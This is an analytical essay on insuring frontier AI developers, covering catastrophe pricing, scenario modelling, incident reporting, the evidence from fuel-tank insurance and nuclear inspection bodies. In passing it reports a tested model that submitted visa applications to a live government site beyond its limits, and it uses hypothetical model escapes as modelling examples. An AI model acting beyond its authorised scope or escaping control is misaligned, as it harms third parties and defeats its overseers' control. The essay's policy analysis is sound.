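Loss frequency is the hardest criterion to meet. Suppose five developers go five years without a catastrophe. They would have this record about 78% of the time if each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and still about 5% of the time if each had an 11% chance. Years of safe operation would therefore give the insurer very little basis for setting a premium.

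### Cyber attacks, reactors, terrorists and pandemics

Insurers have priced other rare disasters, and Trout compares how well they did. His main measure is the loss ratio, the claims insurers pay as a percentage of the premiums they earn. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests they charged too little or had an unexpectedly bad year.

In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion and the WannaCry attack another $60 million. Yet the loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was 32.4%, lower than in earlier years, and premiums stayed steady until 2019. The failure of CrowdStrike's security software in 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums. Trout concludes that cyber insurers had charged enough for disasters of this size.

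The 2017 ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only cyber insurance. Merck claimed its $1.4 billion loss under property policies, so the largest known claim from the attack would not appear in it. Trout also acknowledges that cyber insurers protect themselves with exclusions and with low limits on catastrophic losses.

Cyber loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Schwarcz and Wolff take the premium increases that followed as a sign that insurers had not understood ransomware. Trout blames the pandemic, when employees began working from home before their IT departments were ready and criminals imitated public-health notices. He points out that loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels. But attacks on people working from home are still cyber attacks, so insurers had misjudged the risk they were covering, even if few others foresaw the cause.

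Nuclear insurance has a longer record. A 1981 study found that insurers' premiums implied one core-damage accident for every 400 years of reactor operation. The Rasmussen Report, then the latest government-commissioned estimate, had put the rate at one in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents showed that the insurers had been closer to the truth.

Cautious insurers did better than official experts here, but the 1981 study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, so the premiums may already have reflected that accident. Insurers also charge extra for uncertainty, so an estimate worked out from their premiums may overstate the risk they expected. And core damage does not always lead to catastrophe. Claims after Three Mile Island were small.

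Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism under ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. They had barely reacted to earlier attacks that caused losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars. After the attacks of 11 September, Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover. Specialist firms now sell models of terrorist attacks. Underwriters told researchers that the models are very uncertain but better than nothing.

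Life insurers coped fairly well with the coronavirus pandemic because they had long modelled epidemics and European rules require them to hold capital against one. Business-interruption insurers, which replace the income a company loses when it has to close, had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them.

### Recognised and unrecognised dangers

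Trout concludes that insurers price a danger competently once they have recognised it, even when unsure how likely it is, but fail ruinously with dangers they never considered. He adds that governments and other businesses missed the same dangers.

This distinction is easier to draw after a disaster than before one. Reinsurers had abandoned terrorism cover in Britain in the early 1990s, so the industry already knew of the danger in 2001, but American insurers had failed to imagine an attack on the scale of September 11. The business-interruption insurers who thought they had excluded pandemics must also have considered them, but they lost money because courts read the contracts differently. An insurer can therefore recognise a danger and still lose money by underestimating the largest loss or wording the policy badly.

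The successes also involve dangers whose worst losses may not have happened yet. No American reactor accident has been nearly as severe as Fukushima. A 2023 estimate put insured American losses from a once-in-250-years cyber disaster at $30 billion, ten times what NotPetya cost insurers. American Nuclear Insurers has become confident enough to pass less of its risk to reinsurers. But after inflation it offers little more cover than insurers did in 1957, so its losses from even a very bad accident would be limited.

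Healthy profits before a disaster are poor evidence that insurers have priced it correctly. Suppose they charge enough to cover one disaster a century when the true rate is one every fifty years. They would still have a 55% chance of going thirty years without a disaster, with excellent loss ratios throughout.

Insurers have at least recognised the main dangers of frontier AI. An insurer that specialised in them would be in much the same position as life insurers before the pandemic. Companies that sell property or business-interruption cover, and have never considered how an AI failure could lead to a claim, may face worse surprises.

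### Building a price from scenarios

Without past claims, an insurer can describe a possible catastrophe, trace the steps that would lead to it and estimate the chance of each step. Suppose it is worried about a model that escapes during testing and damages a power grid. With invented figures, the calculation might be:

Yearly chance = 20% (the model escapes) × 5% (it reaches a grid) × 10% (nobody stops it in time) = 0.1%

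If a $2 billion policy has a 0.1% chance of a total loss each year, its expected cost is $2 million a year. The insurer would do the same calculation for other scenarios, total the results, and add its expenses and a return for the investors whose money is at risk.

Errors multiply in such a calculation. If each of the three estimates could be three times too low or too high, the expected cost could be anywhere from about $74,000 to $54 million. The steps may also be connected, because a model clever enough to escape is probably harder to stop afterwards. An insurer that treated the steps as independent would then set the premium too low.

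The calculation is useful to the insurer even if the total is badly wrong. A second barrier around the test environment that halved the chance of escape would halve the expected cost, whether that cost was $74,000 or $54 million. Engineers can test such a barrier even though nobody can test an estimate that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1%.

Experts would have to supply some of the estimates, which would have the weaknesses already seen in Bayesian Truth Serum. Trout also suggests prediction markets, where the odds on bets about future events serve as forecasts, but he thinks these need considerable work before a government could use them to set premiums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists catastrophe modelling among eight things the AI insurance market needs, and warns that traditional actuarial methods will have difficulty keeping pace with the technology.

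### The Treasury's terrorism exercise

The US government already makes insurers practise part of this through its terrorism insurance programme, which shares their losses after an attack and has run an annual exercise called a data call since 2016. Carpenter and colleagues want the government to create a data call for AI.

Each year the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office publishes a detailed scenario with a list of questions. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over several data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time they attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The Treasury gives the exact coordinates of the crash, describes the buildings affected and tells insurers to assume that the cloud service returns within 168 hours.

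Each insurer then works out what the attack would cost under the policies it has sold, including property damage and disability claims. It divides the total into six categories and calculates whether its losses would exceed its deductible, how much it would owe above the deductible, and how much the government would pay. A separate insurance statistics company combines the answers and removes the insurers' names before the Treasury sees them. The Treasury compares the results with estimates from the states.

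Participation has been compulsory since 2017, except for insurers that earn less than $10 million in premiums from relevant policies. At least 90% of relevant insurers respond. According to an estimate in the Federal Register, more than 700 took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in Lloyd's disaster exercises in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

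Carpenter and colleagues argue that this exercise adds systematic estimates of losses, which war games don't produce. The research organisation RAND has already run such games, in which officials respond to an AI system that has escaped human control. Insurers have the staff and the habits to make the estimates. In a separate theoretical paper, some of the same authors argue that imagining disasters in this way would be very valuable even if the estimates were rough, partly because people who think through a disaster also think of ways to prevent it.

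They accept that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than most terrorist attacks and could trigger other catastrophes, but they argue that much of the damage would be familiar. An insurer that can estimate the cost of a biological attack or a long cloud outage can do so whether or not AI was involved.

That is a good argument about the size of a loss, but a premium also depends on how likely the loss is. The Treasury specifies an attack and asks what it would cost. An insurer could answer perfectly without knowing whether to charge for one such attack every ten years or every thousand. Carpenter and colleagues also hope that underwriters would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters, but that would also require someone to estimate likelihood.

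An AI version would need other changes. Insurers calculate what they would owe under their own policies, so an insurer that excluded AI could correctly report no losses from a disaster that ruined its customers. The Treasury would therefore have to ask for uninsured losses as well. Frontier developers would also have to help write the scenarios, because insurers can cost the damage to a data centre but don't know how a model might escape from it. The exercise would still be cheap with these changes, and it would give Congress a much better basis for deciding how large a backstop should be.

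### Incident reports

Insurers could better estimate how likely the early steps towards a catastrophe are if they knew how often AI systems had already taken them. CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to run a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others confidentially report mistakes. CSIS says this is the cheapest of its four proposals and that the other three depend on it.

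The most useful incident reports for pricing catastrophes would be those of near misses. If developers reported forty cases of models escaping test environments, an insurer could study what stopped each one and how many models reached anything important. It could then use evidence instead of guesses for the early steps towards a catastrophe, though it would still have to guess about later steps until a model went further.

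In October 2026, NIST and two federal security agencies issued voluntary guidance that moves towards a common vocabulary. As summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. The definitions exclude actions that a hostile outsider told the agent to take, so a database that used only these definitions would miss most misuse, including a terrorist's attempt to get a model's help with a weapon.

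Compulsory reporting needs even clearer definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law, there is still no settled definition of the "critical" incidents that companies must report.

Existing AI rules have already missed important cases. Californian officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* adds that OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, involving the software repository RubyGems. It attributes such gaps partly to legal uncertainty about what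 the EU rules cover, and calls for stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website instead of filling in a practice form. None were processed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, then said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

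By its 12 November meeting, the task force was offering incentives, but reports differ on who would receive them. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes options to let providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* says the task force is encouraging regulators not to punish companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. But Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg, says the purpose was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. It says officials asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension.

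Which account is right matters a lot, because sparing the developer of a rogue model would weaken its reasons to be careful, while sparing a bank that the model attacked would not. If the protection also covered victims' lawsuits, the developer's insurer would have fewer claims to pay and less reason to prevent accidents.

Agencies can decide not to bring their own cases, but they generally can't cancel a victim's right to sue. A developer might therefore still stay silent for fear that a claimant's lawyer would use its report against it. Congress could offer a better bargain by barring claimants from using a prompt and honest report as evidence, while leaving the developer liable for the harm. Victims would lose little under strict liability. The government would also have to share the reports with insurers so that they could use them for pricing.

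### Ranking one developer against another

At first, even a good database would help insurers price the industry's overall risk more than any one company's. Trout accepts that cyber insurers' loss ratios are weak evidence of whether they charge individual customers accurately. An AI insurer that couldn't judge developers' precautions would probably charge crude premiums based on size and deployment, which would give developers no reason to test more carefully.

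Catastrophe premiums also include a large charge that stays the same however careful the developer is. Suppose investors want 5% a year, or $100 million, for keeping $2 billion ready to pay claims. If a developer has a 1% yearly chance of a loss that uses the full $2 billion, expected claims add $20 million. The premium is then $120 million, or 6% of the limit, which is the bottom of the range Trout reports. A precaution that halved the chance of a loss would reduce expected claims by $10 million, so even a perfectly informed insurer could offer a discount of only about 8%.

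Nuclear insurance offers the best evidence that insurers can rank risks. Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers' inspection ratings partly agree with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the nuclear industry usually keeps private. This agreement shows that the ratings are not random, although the inspectors could all be overlooking the same problem.

An AI insurer would have a harder task than the nuclear inspectors, who compare about a hundred reactors and can learn from decades of minor faults. It would compare perhaps five frontier companies, whose products change several times a year. It could justify discounts for particular precautions, such as a tested second barrier, more easily than an overall safety score.

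An insurer could check its judgements against near misses, by seeing whether the developers it rated poorly had more escapes. But the developer that looked hardest for escapes would find and report the most. Charging by the number of reports would penalise that developer and reward one that kept no records. The insurer would do better to charge for incidents that outsiders discovered first, and for faults that a developer had reported but not fixed.

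## Does insurance prevent harm, or only reduce claims?

An insurer that could rank developers accurately would still rank them by how much they were likely to cost it. A liability insurer profits when fewer claims succeed. It can achieve this by preventing accidents or by defending its customers better, and it has reason to choose whichever is cheaper.

Trout regards legal manoeuvring as the most serious way insurance can fail as regulation. He cites a 2015 study by Talesh, which found that firms insuring employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits and did much less to make workplaces fair. Cyber insurers' use of lawyers to control investigations is another example.

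Claims can also rise without any increase in harm. American courts may take a defendant's insurance into account when they set damages, so an insured company can owe more for the same accident. The most useful studies therefore count accidents, or something close to them, instead of insurers' payments.

### Underground fuel tanks

The best evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from American gas stations. In the late 1980s the federal government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of cover for leaks, which can contaminate drinking water. Owners could buy this cover privately or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that raised most of their money from a fuel tax and charged the same small fee for every tank, typically $100 a year, regardless of the tank's age or condition.

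By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois could not pay their claims. Illinois raised its fuel tax, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses this difference, and records of about 236,000 tanks in the three states, to test whether private insurance reduced leaks.

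| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal safety standards were tightening and many stations closed. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Over eight years this amounted to about 3,200 fewer leaks, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

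The size of the effect depends on how one compares the two states, because Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks. If Michigan's leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50 instead of 2.56. On that basis, private insurance still prevented about 2,000 leaks.

Much of the incentive came from the premium. Zurich, a large insurer, charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks a year early would have saved about $3,300 in premiums, while doing the work early would have cost about $2,700 on reasonable assumptions. Under a state fund, the owner would have saved nothing. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, and most of the rest came from stations closing that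 were especially likely to leak.

Private insurance also gave owners a reason to hide leaks, since Zurich raised the premium by 10% to 20% after one. If owners had stopped reporting leaks, the figures would look much the same. Yin and colleagues cannot rule this out but think it unlikely. An owner who failed to report a suspected leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day. State inspectors checked 30% to 40% of the tanks in Michigan and Illinois each year, and soil tests done before a site closed or changed hands tended to reveal hidden leaks.

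The study measured accidents, but it compared private insurance with a state fund rather than with no insurance. A fund that charges everyone the same is also insurance, with high moral hazard and very little supervision. Private insurance could therefore have led to fewer accidents than the fund without leading to fewer than no insurance would have.

There is some reason to think they had one, because many station owners were judgment-proof. Cleaning up a bad leak could easily cost more than a small station would ever earn. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that small firms escape fines by going bankrupt and ignore orders to manage their risks, and that insurance can work where fines and orders fail. Trout also cites Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve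 the conduct of firms that might otherwise leave their victims unpaid.

### Polluting factories in China

Chinese studies of pollution insurance are less encouraging. *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared changes in firms' behaviour as policies promoting this insurance took effect at different times, and found that firms made significantly less effort to treat polluted water. The effect was weaker where officials supervised firms strictly. The study measured precautions rather than accidents, but a factory that treats less of its waste water probably does more harm. Trout cites a 2023 study of Chinese pollution emissions by Shi and colleagues as evidence that insurance has, at best, a weak net regulatory effect.

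In a third study, *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, Cassidy, Wu and Zhang examined a rule in Shenzhen that required electroplating and circuit-board manufacturers to buy insurance. They compared these firms with other industries and with a neighbouring city that had no such rule. The requirement reduced environmental violations by 0.48 per firm a year, or 72%, which implies a fall from about 0.67 to 0.19.

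But only about half of the firms obeyed the rule, and those that bought insurance committed about 0.09 more violations a year than those that did not. Cassidy and colleagues find some evidence that moral hazard explains this gap better than a tendency for dirtier firms to buy insurance. The gap is small compared with the overall improvement, so firms without insurance must have become cleaner too. They may have expected a bad record to raise their eventual premiums. The prospect of being charged for violations therefore seems to have improved conduct in Shenzhen, while holding a policy seems to have made it somewhat worse. The data include only violations that officials detected, so they measure harm less directly than leaks do.

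### Drivers, police and Swiss houses

In American states with no-fault motor insurance, a driver's own insurer pays for his injuries regardless of who caused the crash. If liability made people drive more carefully, we might expect these states to have more accidents. Trout, citing a 2010 RAND review by Anderson, Heaton and Carroll, reports that research comparing no-fault and liability systems finds no conclusive evidence that no-fault states have more accidents. He infers that liability insurers limit moral hazard about as well as insurers that cover their own customers' injuries.

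That research does measure accidents, but drivers in both kinds of state have insurance, so it cannot show what insurance does. A 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia, which Trout also cites, found strong evidence that motor insurance creates moral hazard. Another study he cites found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount became 30% safer. Motor insurance can apparently make driving more dangerous, and close monitoring can reduce at least some of that added danger. Drivers also risk being hurt in their own crashes, whereas a developer's managers may be far from any accident their model causes.

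In *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016), Rappaport describes how the insurers of American police departments try to influence them. Trout includes the article in a list of success stories that nearly all involve mutuals. The article reports what insurers do, but it cannot establish how many injuries they prevented. A department can lose fewer lawsuits either by using less force or by documenting its use of force more carefully, so losing fewer lawsuits does not by itself show that fewer people were hurt.

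In parts of Switzerland, a public monopoly insures houses. According to Trout, a 2007 study by Kirchgässner shows that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. This is evidence about insurers' effort, and it comes from property insurance, where the insurer pays for a burnt house whether or not anyone was to blame. Legal defence can do little to reduce what the insurer pays for a fire, so a property insurer has a stronger reason to prevent losses than a liability insurer does.

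### Inspections at nuclear plants

American Nuclear Insurers is the closest existing example of the insurer that Trout wants for AI. SWK's blog post *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* describes it as a joint underwriting association of 22 American insurance companies that writes the first layer of liability cover for every nuclear site in the country. This cover is compulsory, and no other insurer competes to provide it. Its staff engineers regularly inspect the plants, and it adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find.

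The premium adjustment is probably a weak incentive. The average premium for a reactor site in 2022 was about $1.3 million, so even halving it would have saved the owner only about $650,000. Inspections are more likely to have an effect because they find faults the owner missed, or because a plant cannot operate without the cover.

All of this is evidence that the insurer tries to prevent accidents. There are no uninsured American reactors to compare with the insured ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also supervises every plant, operators review one another, and an owner whose reactor melts down loses the reactor. The industry has had few serious accidents, but that could be true whether or not the insurer's inspections helped.

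### Testing Trout's conditions

Trout expects insurers to reduce harm most when they cover a few large companies against severe accidents that harm third parties. He adds that the insurer should be a specialist, ideally a mutual, with little competition, and that liability should be strict. The fuel tanks fit this description poorly. They had many owners, most of them small, and several private insurers competed for the business. For one type of three-tank station from 1975, one insurer refused cover, a second charged $3,800 a year and a third charged $5,610. The average leak cost $125,000 to clean up, though Trout lists tank leaks alongside oil spills as catastrophic pollution.

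Insurers in Michigan could judge much of a tank's risk from its age, material and number of walls, without sending an engineer to each station, so they did not need a few large customers. Having a few large customers matters when assessing the risk requires expensive expert work, as it would with a frontier model. The Michigan case therefore suggests that the real condition is whether an insurer can afford to assess the risk.

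The focus on accidents to strangers has a better theoretical basis. Customers who can see that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy from someone else, so the manufacturer already has a reason to make it safer. Competition can even lead companies to spend too much on safety to win one another's customers. Strangers have no such influence over a company. But the evidence that insurance works better for severe accidents than for routine ones is thin. Trout contrasts routine pollution in China with tank leaks and oil spills, but these cases differ in much more than severity, and the Shenzhen study found a large benefit for ordinary violations. He also cites a laboratory experiment in which moral hazard was weaker for very unlikely losses, but the participants were individuals rather than companies.

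The case for specialist insurers rests mainly on reports of what they do. American Nuclear Insurers and the law firms' mutuals do more than most insurers to prevent harm, and Trout says even sceptics accept that niche insurers can be quite effective. But researchers may have been drawn to unusually active insurers. The evidence against flat-fee funds is firmer. Michigan's old fund went broke, and leaks fell sharply after it closed. Trout expects the same weakness in the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil.

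Insurers should have more reason to invest in prevention when competition is limited, because rivals are less able to poach the customers they have made safer. The Swiss study supports this. In Michigan, the law required everyone to have cover and the precautions were already on the market, so competing insurers had less to lose from encouraging them. A monopoly seems most useful where somebody still has to invent the precautions, which is more true of AI than of fuel tanks.

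### Why a monopoly might resist better safety standards

A monopoly insurer can do harm, however, if liability depends on negligence. Courts usually judge negligence by comparing a company's conduct with the industry's normal practice, although in theory a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that would prevent more harm than it costs. An insurer of the whole industry therefore has a reason to keep normal practice from improving.

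Suppose it insures five developers, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing $2 billion of harm. All of them follow normal practice, so victims can prove negligence in only one case in ten. A new technique halves the chance of an accident. If two developers adopt it, courts start to regard the other three as negligent, and those three lose every case. The table shows the yearly averages.

| Developers using the technique (all figures invented) | Expected harm | Insurer pays under negligence | Insurer pays under strict liability |
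|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Two | $80 million | $62 million | $80 million |
| All five | $50 million | $5 million | $50 million |

Under negligence, the insurer's bill rises sixfold when the first two developers become safer. Even if the insurer could persuade all five to adopt the technique at once, it would save only $5 million a year. If the technique cost $20 million a year, the insurer would have no reason to pay for it, although the technique would prevent $50 million of harm. Under strict liability, the insurer would gain each time another developer adopted the technique.

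Trout adds that a monopoly insurer under a negligence rule might oppose developers that wanted to raise the standard themselves. He doesn't think it always would, because better standards could still save it money if the danger were very high or claims varied wildly from year to year. It could also profit from gradual, predictable improvement, because it would collect premiums based on the old level of risk while claims fell.

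The fuel tank rules required owners to report and clean up any detectable leak, so an insurer could save little by arguing that its customer had followed normal practice. Michigan's success is therefore better evidence for insurance under strict duties than for insurance in general.

### From fuel tanks to frontier models

Michigan's insurers knew a great deal about tanks. Boyd and Kunreuther put the number of tanks in the United States at about 1.4 million, with 185,000 confirmed leaks. Steel corrodes in much the same way from year to year, and an owner could buy a double-walled tank that was very unlikely to leak. An insurer of frontier AI would have no comparable record and no equivalent of the double-walled tank. A safeguard that worked on one model might also fail on its successor.

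The roughly 20% reduction in tank accidents is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much insurance would reduce AI accidents. The more general lesson for AI is that insurance weakens the incentive to take precautions when it ignores them, but can restore it by rewarding precautions insurers can see. For the richest developers, the reward would have to be permission to operate, because a premium worth a day's revenue matters little to Anthropic, while $3,300 matters to a gas station.

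Nobody could repeat the Michigan study on frontier developers either. If five developers each had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be one every twenty years on average. If insurance halved the risk, there would be one every forty years, and it would take generations to tell the difference. A government would have to judge the insurer by earlier signs, such as how quickly developers fixed dangerous faults. It would need its own inspectors to check those signs, and they would have no ready equivalent of the soil tests that exposed hidden leaks.

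### Releasing a dangerous capability by accident

Insurance has the best chance of preventing harm when a developer releases a model without realising what it can do, or loses control of one during testing. In these cases the developer makes the important decisions itself, the victims would mostly be strangers to it, and there are only a few frontier developers to insure. An insurer could require independent tests for dangerous abilities before a release and a second barrier around models in testing.

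The other conditions would not arise without government action. Developers have no specialist insurer with billions of dollars at stake, and they can operate without one. Strict liability would also matter because a developer that had followed the industry's usual tests could otherwise argue that it had not been negligent. With a mandate, strict liability and access to unreleased models, an insurer could plausibly reduce the risk by more than its cover increased it. That conclusion rests mostly on theory and the practice of American Nuclear Insurers, because no study has measured the net effect of insurers' oversight on risk in a comparable industry.

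The timing of an insurer's intervention would matter more for AI than it did for underground tanks. An owner who discovers a leak can dig up the tank, but a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't recall every copy. The insurer would have to refuse permission before the weights are published, because a higher premium the following year would come too late.

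### Deliberate misuse

Insurance is less likely to prevent harm when an outsider uses a model to attack people. The insurer can influence the developer but not the attacker, who can change methods whenever a safeguard begins to work. Better protection at one company may also lead the attacker to another. Trout reports that cyber insurers have struggled with these problems, and accepts that insurers "will never replace the police".

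Kidnap insurance is a partial exception. It can encourage kidnappers, who expect an insured victim's family to pay more, and there is some anecdotal evidence that banning it reduced kidnappings. But where it is legal, a small group of insurers has worked hard to limit this effect, which scholars think was possible because the market is concentrated. AI liability cover would tempt criminals less, because a terrorist gains nothing from the developer's insurance. A single insurer could also require every frontier developer to adopt the same safeguards, so that an attacker could not switch to one with weaker safeguards, though he could still use a model from a company outside the scheme.

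Strict liability helps less when an attacker misuses a model. The claimant no longer has to prove that the developer was careless, but the insurer can still argue that the attacker would have succeeded without the model. If a terrorist also used textbooks, a search engine and another company's model, making that argument might cost less than improving safeguards.

An insurer could still help with precautions within the developer's control. It could check how well the developer protects its models from theft, or hire testers to see whether a model refuses to help with weapons. These checks might prevent some attacks, but the evidence gives little reason to expect a large effect. Governments would still need to investigate suspects and restrict access to dangerous materials.

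### Harm that appears years later

Insurers have done worst at preventing injuries that take years to appear. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s brought ruinously expensive lawsuits decades later. By then an employer might have closed, and a higher premium would have come too late to prevent the exposure.

AI could cause similar harm. Suppose a model helps to design a chemical that people start using in 2027 and that gives them cancer in 2040. Under an occurrence policy, which covers incidents that happen during the policy period, the 2027 insurer would have to pay. That gives it some reason to be careful, but its underwriters could still charge too little, report good profits and leave their successors to pay the claims. Under a claims-made policy, which covers claims that arrive during the policy period, the 2040 insurer would pay, so the 2027 insurer could ignore the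 danger.

A permanent monopoly would reduce this problem but not remove it. The same insurer would probably still be there in 2040, but the developer might have gone out of business, the people who approved the model would have left, and companies that joined a mutual later would be paying for a decision they had no part in. Victims would also have to show which model had contributed to the chemical, perhaps long after the records were gone.

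Trout accepts that insurers struggle with delayed harms, even though firms' incentives to prevent them are especially poor. A government should not count on insurance to prevent such harms from AI. It could require developers to keep records for decades, which would help victims, and charge developers a fee when they train a model, while they can still change their plans. Neither measure would identify the danger in time, so the government would also need its own rules for testing models before release.

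## Can a mutual owned by AI developers be trusted to supervise them?

Trout thinks a mutual is the type of insurer most likely to reduce harm, but the developers it supervised would elect its board. Each developer would want the others to be careful because it would share their losses. But it would also want low premiums and easy inspections for itself, and would benefit if a new rival couldn't get cover.

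### What the owners would vote for

Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a $60 billion accident, and their mutual pays the first $2 billion of damage. Outside tests before each release would halve that chance but cost each developer $100 million a year in delayed sales. The tests would be worthwhile for society, because they would prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm a year at a cost of $500 million, but they would reduce the mutual's expected claims by only $50 million a year.

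A monopoly insurer with outside shareholders would probably demand the tests, since it would save $50 million and the developers would pay for the delay. The mutual's owners would save the same $50 million but also bear the delay's $500 million cost, so on these figures they would vote against the tests. Trout likes mutuals partly because the insurer and its customers have the same interests, but here those shared interests would weaken supervision.

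A developer that expected to pay the other $58 billion itself would want the tests anyway. The conflict is therefore worst when the owners can't pay for a disaster, underestimate the danger or are too worried about the race to care. Insurance is supposed to correct these weaknesses, but in a mutual the developers who have them would choose the insurer's directors.

However, part of each developer's $100 million is business it would lose to rivals during testing. If all five had to test, they would lose fewer customers to one another, and each might accept a rule it would never adopt alone. This is the best argument for letting competitors supervise each other. But such a rule is an agreement between competitors to release products later, which antitrust law may forbid.

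### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The best precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. It inspects plants but doesn't insure them. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls INPO's design unusual because the industry oversees INPO while giving it authority to press individual members to change. Reddy argues that operators founded INPO partly because they would owe retrospective premiums if another operator's negligence caused a large accident.

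INPO has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, according to its own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026). Some of the staff are on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and INPO also expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025.

INPO inspectors visit each plant about every two years, alternating between a full peer review and a smaller visit. A full review usually involves 18 to 25 experts, who examine areas such as maintenance, fire protection and training, and watch the operators handle simulated emergencies. They compare what they see with standards that often go beyond federal rules. INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5 and reports the results to the company's chief executive. If a plant falls far enough short of the standards, the reviewers record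 an "area for improvement", as INPO's Jeff Place explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO later checks that the operator has fixed the problem.

Between visits, operators send INPO performance data every month and report the most urgent events within six working days. INPO turns the most important lessons into recommendations that every member must follow, and it monitors weak plants more closely. If an operator resists, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the operator's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the operator's membership.

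Losing INPO membership could also endanger a plant's insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the operators' mutual, provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). NEIL's members have told INPO to give their evaluation reports to NEIL, which checks them for problems that could affect whether it can insure the members. Devanney, a blogger scornful of the NRC, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He is partisan, but the claim is plausible because federal rules require every site to carry property insurance and there is hardly anywhere else to buy it.

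An AI mutual could copy two features of this arrangement. The inspectors work for a separate organisation, so the insurer can't soften a report to keep a customer happy. A bad report also threatens the plant's permission to operate, which matters far more to its owner than a discount.

NEIL is a less useful precedent for the insurance itself. It mainly pays for damage to its members' own property, so it has much less to gain from legal manoeuvring than an AI liability mutual would. Nuclear operators also have fewer secrets to protect from one another. If OpenAI lent engineers to inspect an unreleased Anthropic model, they could return knowing how it worked. Trout suggests such loans because developers employ most of the experts, but the mutual would need to rely mainly on permanent staff and outside testers.

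### The regulator behind the institute

INPO has always worked alongside a public regulator, the NRC, which can close a plant. The NRC uses some of INPO's data and can send staff to observe certain inspections if the operator agrees. When INPO finds something that an operator should report to the NRC, it tells the operator. If the operator has broken a federal rule and still doesn't report it, INPO accepts an obligation to make sure the NRC finds out.

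In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how much INPO needed the regulator's support at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator, the NRC, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put much more pressure on the company's board, and the company's top executives left.

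An AI mutual would have no regulator like this behind it. A promise to report violations of federal rules would also achieve little, because few federal rules cover frontier AI.

### Better performance and secret scores
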